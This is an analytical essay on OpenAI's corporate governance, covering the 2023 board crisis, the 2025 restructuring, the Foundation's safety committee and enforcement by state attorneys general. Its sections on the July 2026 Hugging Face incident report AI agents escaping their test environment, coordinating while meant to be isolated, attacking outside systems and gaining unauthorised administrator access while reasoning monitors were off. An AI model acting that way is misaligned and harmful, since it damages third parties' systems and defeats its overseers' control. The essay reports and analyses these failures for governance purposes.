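Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies abandon their social commitments under pressure from takeover bidders and dispersed shareholders. OpenAI had no such shareholders, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the company's pull towards profit to its "superstakeholders", the employees and Microsoft.

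A young company that is short of cash can't afford to pay scarce researchers and suppliers entirely in money, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in equity. Owning equity changes how much risk the recipients want. Suppose a cautious plan would leave a company worth $100 billion, while a reckless one offers an even chance of $300 billion or nothing. An employee paid only a salary has good reason to prefer the cautious plan, because it protects their job. An employee who owns 0.01 per cent of the company would have $10 million under the cautious plan and an average of $15 million under the reckless one, so may prefer to gamble. Staff and suppliers who want to gamble can then use their leverage over the board.

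Some facts fit this well. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered revaluing those shares at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft also had clear leverage. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

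The board may not have been defending the mission against profit when it dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because it was concerned about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. If that is right, the employees showed that they could defeat the mission body, but they did not overrule a choice of safety over revenue, so the episode supports a narrower claim than amoral drift.

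WilmerHale lacked a court's neutrality, however, because a committee of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement, commissioned its review. OpenAI did not release the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors testified they had dismissed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". A board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether the company is serving its mission, even if no particular product is unsafe.

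Greed also explains only part of what the staff did. Sutskever's stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, yet he had voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he changed his mind because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati had accused Altman of "creating chaos" but still wanted him to stay, and said the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". An employee who cared only about the mission might also have signed the letter to keep OpenAI from collapsing. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account is speculative.

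The chapter's first remedy is to tie employees' equity to safety. Staff would receive more shares after about three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it did not. An independent body such as Anthropic's trust would measure this, because a board that had drifted from its mission could manipulate the results. Three years is too short to detect dangers that might take decades to appear, but a much longer wait would put off recruits.

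A second remedy is to raise money through special kinds of debt and pay staff in cash. The company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met agreed social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the existing owners. Few investors are willing to lend on such terms, and OpenAI's costs are very high. These limits are part of the chapter's case against relying on private arrangements.

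Neither safety-linked shares nor cash pay would clearly have saved the board in November 2023. Safety-linked shares would not have settled a dispute about candour, and Microsoft was prepared to compensate employees for what they gave up by leaving. Cash pay would have removed employees' interest in the share price, but they could still have left together out of loyalty to Altman, and Microsoft would still have owned the servers OpenAI used.

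### Whether the structure or the board failed

In June 2023, Altman offered the board's power over him as a reassurance to the public, saying, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) reports that after his return, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that "it turns out that they couldn't fire him". On this reading, the structure failed at its most important task, which was to let the board remove him.

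The aftermath partly supports this reading. Altman helped choose the people who then oversaw the review of his own dismissal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after his return. That looks more like internal than external capture, because Microsoft gained no vote and failed to keep Summers out. But Altman also made concessions. He came back without a board seat and accepted an investigation, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

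WilmerHale's findings support a different reading, that the structure worked and the directors used it badly. The firm found that the directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They moved on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no warning, held no full inquiry and did not let Altman respond to their concerns. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Nadella called their handling of it "amateur city". He was hardly impartial, since Microsoft was a defendant in the case, but Murati and Shear had also pressed the board for a better explanation. The directors had Sutskever's long document but chose not to publish its evidence.

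The board had reason to keep its plan secret, because Altman was popular and had links to investors, and advance warning would have given him time to organise. But the directors could still have secured a successor who supported the decision before they announced it. They gave Murati less than a day's notice, and she spent her brief tenure trying to reverse the dismissal.

On a third reading, no board could have won without the support of staff and investors. By Monday this was probably true. Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's employees and was ready to spend almost twice what it had invested in the company to do so. On Friday the outcome was less certain, because Microsoft was still publicly backing Murati, and because Nadella's testimony suggests that he made the offer mainly for fear of losing the staff to a rival. If Murati and the senior researchers had supported the dismissal, Microsoft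 would have had much less reason to intervene. The board's mistakes therefore seem to have mattered most at the start, before the employees and Microsoft could act together.

Staff and investors could effectively veto board decisions, though none of OpenAI's governing documents gave them that power. Unlike a formal consent right, this kind of veto can apply to any decision, but it works only if its holders can credibly threaten to leave. A mission body can weaken that threat in advance, for example by spreading the operator's computing contracts across several suppliers. OpenAI has since done this for commercial reasons, signing a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business in November 2025. Existing researchers are much harder to replace than computing suppliers.

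## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI Group since 2025

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the business but could not uphold its dismissal of the chief executive when staff and Microsoft opposed it. Since October 2025 its control has been narrower. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the operator, OpenAI Group PBC, and must approve a short list of major changes. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also halt the release of a model. The operator's board decides everything else.

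The Foundation has more control than OpenAI first offered. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder under OpenAI's plan of December 2024. The present terms come from the restructuring agreements, which record what OpenAI promised before the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object.

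### Shares and votes

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had about 2 per cent of the equity and a right to all profits above the investors' caps. The restructuring abolished the caps, so whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how likely enormous profits are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

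The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. If OpenAI Group's total number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed where caution might serve the public better.

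The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive. By September 2026 they were worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would have cost the Foundation about $2 billion. In March it had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

The Foundation controls the board through Class N common stock, which only it holds, rather than through these shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the operator's directors for as long as it keeps that stock, and it can also remove them.

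Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. In October 2025 the other shareholders owned 74 per cent of the company, so about nine in ten of their shares would have had to vote for removal. They would have needed Microsoft's support, because the rest of them held only 47 per cent. Even if they removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement, though the threat of removal may still influence directors who want to keep their jobs.

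The operator also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the company or its material assets, amend the corporate governance guidelines, or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions, it needs the same consent to create other stock that votes on directors. It also needs consent to change its own charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the Foundation's rights.

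| Decision | Who decides | Who can block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the operator's directors | Foundation's board | Nobody, while the Foundation holds the Class N stock |
| Removing them | Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit | Nobody, but the Foundation alone chooses replacements |
| Ordinary business | Operator's board | Foundation's board, by replacing directors |
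| Sale of the company or change of mission | Operator's board | Foundation's board, by withholding approval |
| Release of a model | Operator | SSC, by requiring safeguards or halting the release |
| Staff and technology for the Foundation's work | Operator and Foundation together | Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree |

The Foundation's own board may give up the Class N stock, which is the weakest point in these arrangements. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the operator's mission, or a charter amendment that weakens its rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to object, but the agreement grants no veto to anyone outside the Foundation.

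### The rule for safety and security

OpenAI Group's directors balance competing interests on most questions, as the directors of any public benefit corporation must. On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee.

This removes one motive for a reckless release, but it doesn't settle what a conscientious director should do. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has previously suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who believes that can approve a fast release on mission grounds alone, and the company will earn as much as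 if the director had approved it for profit.

The mission's wording may make this easier. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Not For Private Gain still rates OpenAI as compliant with its promise to keep the mission unchanged, because it has found no public change since then.

The SSC applies the rule. It oversees safety and security in the development and release of models, and a contract between the Foundation and the operator is meant to give it the right to approve the operator's actions in this area. It can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the operator's board. He can attend all of its meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its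 directors regularly receive, along with any additional information they are given on AI safety.

The SSC is nevertheless a committee of the Foundation's board. The agreement with California requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but does not require permission, so the full board could probably narrow the committee's powers. Nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the operator's board.

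### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. Many other times, he said, it asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers delayed the release. He also testified that nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

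This is a real change from 2023, when the board's removal of the chief executive lasted four days. Staff and investors can accept a delay to one product much more easily than the loss of a chief executive, and a committee with a recognised place in the release process does not have to improvise. But the testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what worried the committee. It is equally consistent with two short postponements for missing paperwork and two serious disputes over dangerous systems. The lack of pushback could mean that the operator respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

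At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the operator as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its legal role. Not For Private Gain still found the description worrying because it leaves out the oversight that the restructuring agreements assign to the Foundation.

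Astra, a model that OpenAI judged to have critical hacking capabilities, was a harder test. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, contained no specific safeguards for models at that level, although OpenAI was supposed to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its precautions for Astra. OpenAI promised in August to update the framework and released the model in early September.

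The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. The committee presumably allowed Astra's release, but its reasons are not public. It can demand more than the framework does, so it could still act when the framework was outdated. But the outdated framework left no agreed standard by which anyone else could judge the committee's decision.

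### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and about 700 of them took part. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI knew and when, mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- **May:** A team noticed agents communicating with each other when they should have been isolated, but did not understand what this meant.
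- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- **The following weekend:** Agents attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it also reported to the police.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It had taken about a week to find out.
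- **18 August:** OpenAI promised new safeguards and said it was slowing its training of models in the meantime.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted its largest training run.

Employees therefore saw warning signs about two months before the attack. One later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running during these tests. It is less clear when senior executives heard about the May and June warnings, or whether any director knew of them before the attack.

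It is also not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes, or whether it had a say in restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation. That is part of the committee's job, but it was also responsible for overseeing the safety processes that failed, so it is partly reviewing its own work. InternetUA reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his view.

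If nobody told the SSC, its rights to information failed. Kolter may attend every meeting of the operator's board and read everything its directors read, but this does not help if employees' warnings never reach the board. More staff and direct access to incident reports would make this failure less likely. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger or was unwilling to intervene, and different members might be the only remedy.

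The incident also happened during internal testing, where the committee's best-known power, over model releases, does not apply. The committee oversees this testing, but it may involve hundreds of small decisions a week, too many for part-time directors to approve one by one. The committee could instead set conditions in advance, for example that no test of hacking skills may run without monitoring, or that an escape automatically stops all similar tests until the committee has reviewed the escape.

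The attack shows that a committee with the power to stop any release can still leave a dangerous gap. It does not prove that OpenAI's structure is worse than others. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the incident in November. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

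### The criticisms of September 2026

Not For Private Gain reviewed the first ten months of the new structure in September. The coalition, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, wants the Foundation to have more power. It credited OpenAI with Kolter's two delays and rated many of the commitments as met or presumably met. Its main criticisms concerned the people who exercise the Foundation's rights and the resources they have.

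At the time of writing, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the operator's board. The Foundation can replace the operator's directors, but this power is a weak check if the same people sit on both boards, because they would have to dismiss themselves. Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each organisation, and can satisfy the law by keeping those duties separate.

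OpenAI says the overlap prevents "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. Two of the nonprofit's former outside directors testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and directors who sit on both boards should hear of such things sooner. But the observer seat is a better compromise because it gives the observer information without any responsibility for the company's profits.

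The coalition also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the operator. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the known appointments were for grants and general operations. It had no chief executive. All members of the SSC are part-time directors. Unless they have their own experts, they have to rely on OpenAI's employees to test models and explain the results.

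A lack of money would not explain a shortage of staff at the Foundation, because the operator must supply, free of charge, the people and technology the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage would therefore mean either that the operator is breaking the agreement or that the Foundation has not insisted on more. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the contract that sets out this support is not public.

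OpenAI has also not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", the term that determines when directors must ignore shareholders' interests and which actions need the SSC's approval. Nor has it published the September 2024 board resolution and the SSC's contract with the operator, which set out the committee's detailed powers. The term clearly covers a new model that can help users hack into networks. It might also cover OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to reveal whether the SSC had reviewed that contract. Lobbying against a safety law could affect the public's safety more than many product releases, but the agreements do not explicitly extend the rule to lobbying.

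The directors' outside interests raise a separate concern. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. OpenAI profiles both companies as customers on its website. Customers may want safe products as much as anyone, but they also want early access and good terms.

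The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, adds three directors with business ties to OpenAI, based on evidence from Musk v. Altman. Altman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. By these accounts, five of the nine dual-board directors have business ties to OpenAI beyond their board seats, including Altman, its chief executive.

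None of this shows that any of them voted improperly. The agreements require most of the operator's directors to be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. However, the operator's own board decides who meets that test. Not For Private Gain noted that Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI passes easily on a narrow definition.

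### Paul Christiano and the other changes

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the coalition's review point by point, but it has since changed some of what the coalition criticised. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

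Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the operator's board. He kept his government post and committed to recusing himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation's announcement ties these recusals to his role as a government adviser, so they appear to limit his government work and not his work on the SSC.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee technical expertise that outside directors often lack, and a member who has publicly called the danger acute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid AI progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should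 judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

The restructuring agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* says Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks early, but suggests that OpenAI may have timed the announcement to improve its image after the summer's incidents.

The wording of the agreement with California leaves some room for doubt. It promised that at least one "current" director besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI's own description was that a second director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this meant that someone already on both boards would leave the operator's. Christiano was not a director at the time. The difference affects the numbers:

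| | Foundation directors | Of whom on both boards | Share on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| If an existing director had left the operator's board | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| After the appointments of July and September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

On any of these figures, the dual-board directors have a large majority. Two independent members can question a decision and record their objections, but they cannot remove an operator's director without persuading at least four colleagues who serve with that director on the operator's board. They may have more influence within the SSC, where a smaller group decides.

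OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that the company will give up progress for safety. It is weaker evidence about the Foundation, because it is unclear whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

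OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began in November. Staff from these four outside organisations work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. In principle, they could supply some of the independent expertise that the SSC lacks.

Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers found the terms much narrower. Only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards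 yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Access to employees matters because employees noticed the signs in May and June. Safety researchers have also contacted the board directly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed sent a letter to members of its board. They warned that AI developers might lose the ability to observe how their models reason, and asked for safety audits by independent organisations. OpenAI said it fully agreed with their proposals.

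The company said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns, and the SSC depends on them to learn what managers have missed or left out. A confidential channel from staff to the SSC that the operator could not monitor would reduce that risk.

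### The mission report and a stock market listing

At least once a year, the operator must publish a report showing its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. None was out when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since.

The agreement specifies little about what the report must contain and assigns the writing to the operator rather than the Foundation, so a promotional account of useful products might satisfy the agreement. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how the SSC learned of the summer's incidents, what it did about them, what staff and money it has, and which directors count as independent.

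The coalition also wants to know whether OpenAI still stands by the promise in its charter of principles to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The agreements require the company to publish the charter, but the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that would bind the company to it.

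A stock market listing, which could come in 2027, would put the Foundation's rights under more strain. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly how those rights would work afterwards. The agreement with California does not end them when the company lists. They last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. Many listed companies have a special class of shares that controls the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the SSC's contractual rights will continue after a listing.

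Even if the Foundation keeps all its rights, a stock market listing could weaken its protection. New shares would dilute its 26 per cent stake, and it might sell some of its own shares to fund grants. If its stake fell to 15 per cent, the votes needed to remove a director against its wishes would drop from about 90 to 78 per cent of the other shares. Funds that specialise in pressing boards for higher returns could also buy shares. They still could not appoint directors, but they could threaten to remove up to a third of the board each year, and if the share price fell, directors would see every day what a delayed release costs.

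### A safety committee required by law

The SSC exists because OpenAI set it up and then promised the attorneys general to keep it. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board safety committee. A company could not abolish its committee or quietly reduce its powers by amending a contract. The rule would also cover OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and a common legal duty would at least ensure that each of them had directors responsible for safety.

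A compulsory committee might still be weaker than the SSC. At an ordinary startup, investors choose most of the directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A committee of these directors would not have to put safety first unless the law also changed their duties, as OpenAI's charter does for safety and security. Another advantage of the SSC is that its chair cannot sit on the operator's board. A startup without a mission body has no second board to draw such a chair from, though the law could require the committee to include outsiders.

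OpenAI's experience suggests that the details of such a law would matter more than the committee's existence. The SSC has broad formal authority, including over releases that meet every threshold, yet nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it knew about two months of warning signs. A statute could require companies to report any escape from a test environment to the committee within a day or two, give the committee its own technical staff and budget, and protect employees who contact it. It could also define which decisions need the committee's approval and require companies to publish a summary of each refusal or delay. Most of these rules would cost little compared with training a model, and OpenAI could adopt them without waiting for a law.

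## State attorneys general as enforcers of OpenAI's mission

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors fail to protect its mission, the job falls to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' elected chief lawyers. An attorney general normally has no say in who controls a private company, but OpenAI's parent is a charity. The shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who misuse its money. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too loosely defined to sue. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and no court could hear a case from everyone who objected to a product launch, so the law lets a public official sue on the public's behalf.

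The attorneys general of Delaware and California share the role because the nonprofit has ties to both states. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) stated that it incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware in December 2015 and has its main office in San Francisco. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even if the charity is from another state. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, argued that California had a particularly good claim because OpenAI had built up its assets there and had little contact with Delaware. It cited a 1964 case, Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians, to show that the attorney general can investigate a charity's transactions.

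### How OpenAI's plan changed

In December 2024 OpenAI said it would explore turning its commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own part of the new company but no longer control it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025).

On 9 April 2025, more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI and halt its planned restructuring. They were mainly concerned about the charity's assets, which they doubted OpenAI would protect, and they feared that other startups would begin as nonprofits and later convert for private gain. That month, former OpenAI employees and legal scholars signed a separate open letter from Not For Private Gain to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The signatories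 were more concerned about control, because a fair price for the nonprofit's stake would not help the nonprofit stop a dangerous product.

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. But ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the campaigners' April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

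The attorneys general kept pressing OpenAI on safety while they reviewed the revised plan. In September they met its lawyers in Delaware, then wrote to the company about the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length with its chatbot and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The San Mateo Daily Journal quotes their conclusion that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work". OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers in the agreement it signed with California the following month.

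Bonta and Jennings announced on 28 October that they would not oppose the restructuring. Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and negotiated extensively, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the restructuring agreements, but they are not equally good evidence of the officials' influence:

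- **The nonprofit's control of the operator.** OpenAI abandoned its plan to end this control after talks with the officials. It is hard to separate their influence from the campaigners', because the campaigners were asking the officials to act.
- **Notices and regular meetings.** These exist to keep the attorneys general informed, so they almost certainly came from the negotiations.
- **The powers of the safety committee.** The nonprofit's board had set these out in September 2024, and the agreement with California describes the committee's approval right as consistent with existing practice. The officials made the committee harder to weaken, but they did not invent it.

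OpenAI also had a commercial reason to settle, because a lawsuit from either state might have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025. That deadline probably gave the attorneys general more bargaining power.

Critics wanted more from the attorneys general. The coalition Not For Private Gain still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". In May 2026 another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, according to the Economic Security Project. It wanted the nonprofit to receive what it was owed before OpenAI listed on the stock market, after which new shareholders would make the deal much harder to change. It also asked Bonta to review whether the Foundation's board was independent enough.

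EyesOnOpenAI separately complained to Bonta about OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. The coalition argued in a letter quoted by ArcaMax that, because OpenAI insiders held shares in Cerebras, the contract was subject to the procedures California requires before a charity approves a deal that benefits its directors. Bonta does not appear to have reopened the restructuring in response to either request.

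### What the officials can do now

California's powers come partly from the agreement and partly from general law. The table sets out the main ones.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | The attorney general's office can meet senior executives every quarter and Foundation directors twice a year | OpenAI largely controls what it reveals |
| Advance notice | OpenAI must wait at least 21 days after telling the office about certain major changes | The office has no automatic veto |
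| Outside experts | The Foundation pays for experts to review those changes | It does not have to pay for experts to investigate safety incidents |
| Subpoena | The office can demand documents during an investigation | OpenAI may answer slowly or incompletely |
| Lawsuit | A court can enforce the agreement, charity law or consumer law | A case may take years |

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the 21 days begin only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, so a vague notice does not start the period. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock without amending the operator's charter, OpenAI would probably have to treat that as a change of control, but the memorandum does not say so explicitly.

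Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information, and he reserved all his other legal rights. If he found that OpenAI had withheld an important fact, he would have grounds to challenge the restructuring itself, although a judge might hesitate to undo a deal that thousands of employees and investors had since relied on.

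Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This gives OpenAI a second official to satisfy, and either attorney general could try to challenge a sale if the other were reluctant.

### California's lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the officials' first major test after the restructuring. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

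*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, contains two claims, one of them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left out or removed protections that its released models have. He says staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also blames the company for letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

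The other claim is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he also argues the potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing.

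According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents are confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have done no damage outside the company, but their number makes it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated accident. Bonta also alleges that agents reached foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

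Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI.

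Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the court to make the company restore money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

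The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty, because it would apply to future experiments.

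Neither claim is for breach of the restructuring agreements or of charity law, and the complaint's opening pages do not mention the agreements. Bonta has not explained why, but consumer law has practical advantages. It carries penalties that the agreement lacks, and he can prove a statement was misleading by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did. To show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, he would need evidence of what they knew and why they let the tests continue. The Foundation's control over safety decisions therefore remains untested in court, even though the state has sued over such a decision.

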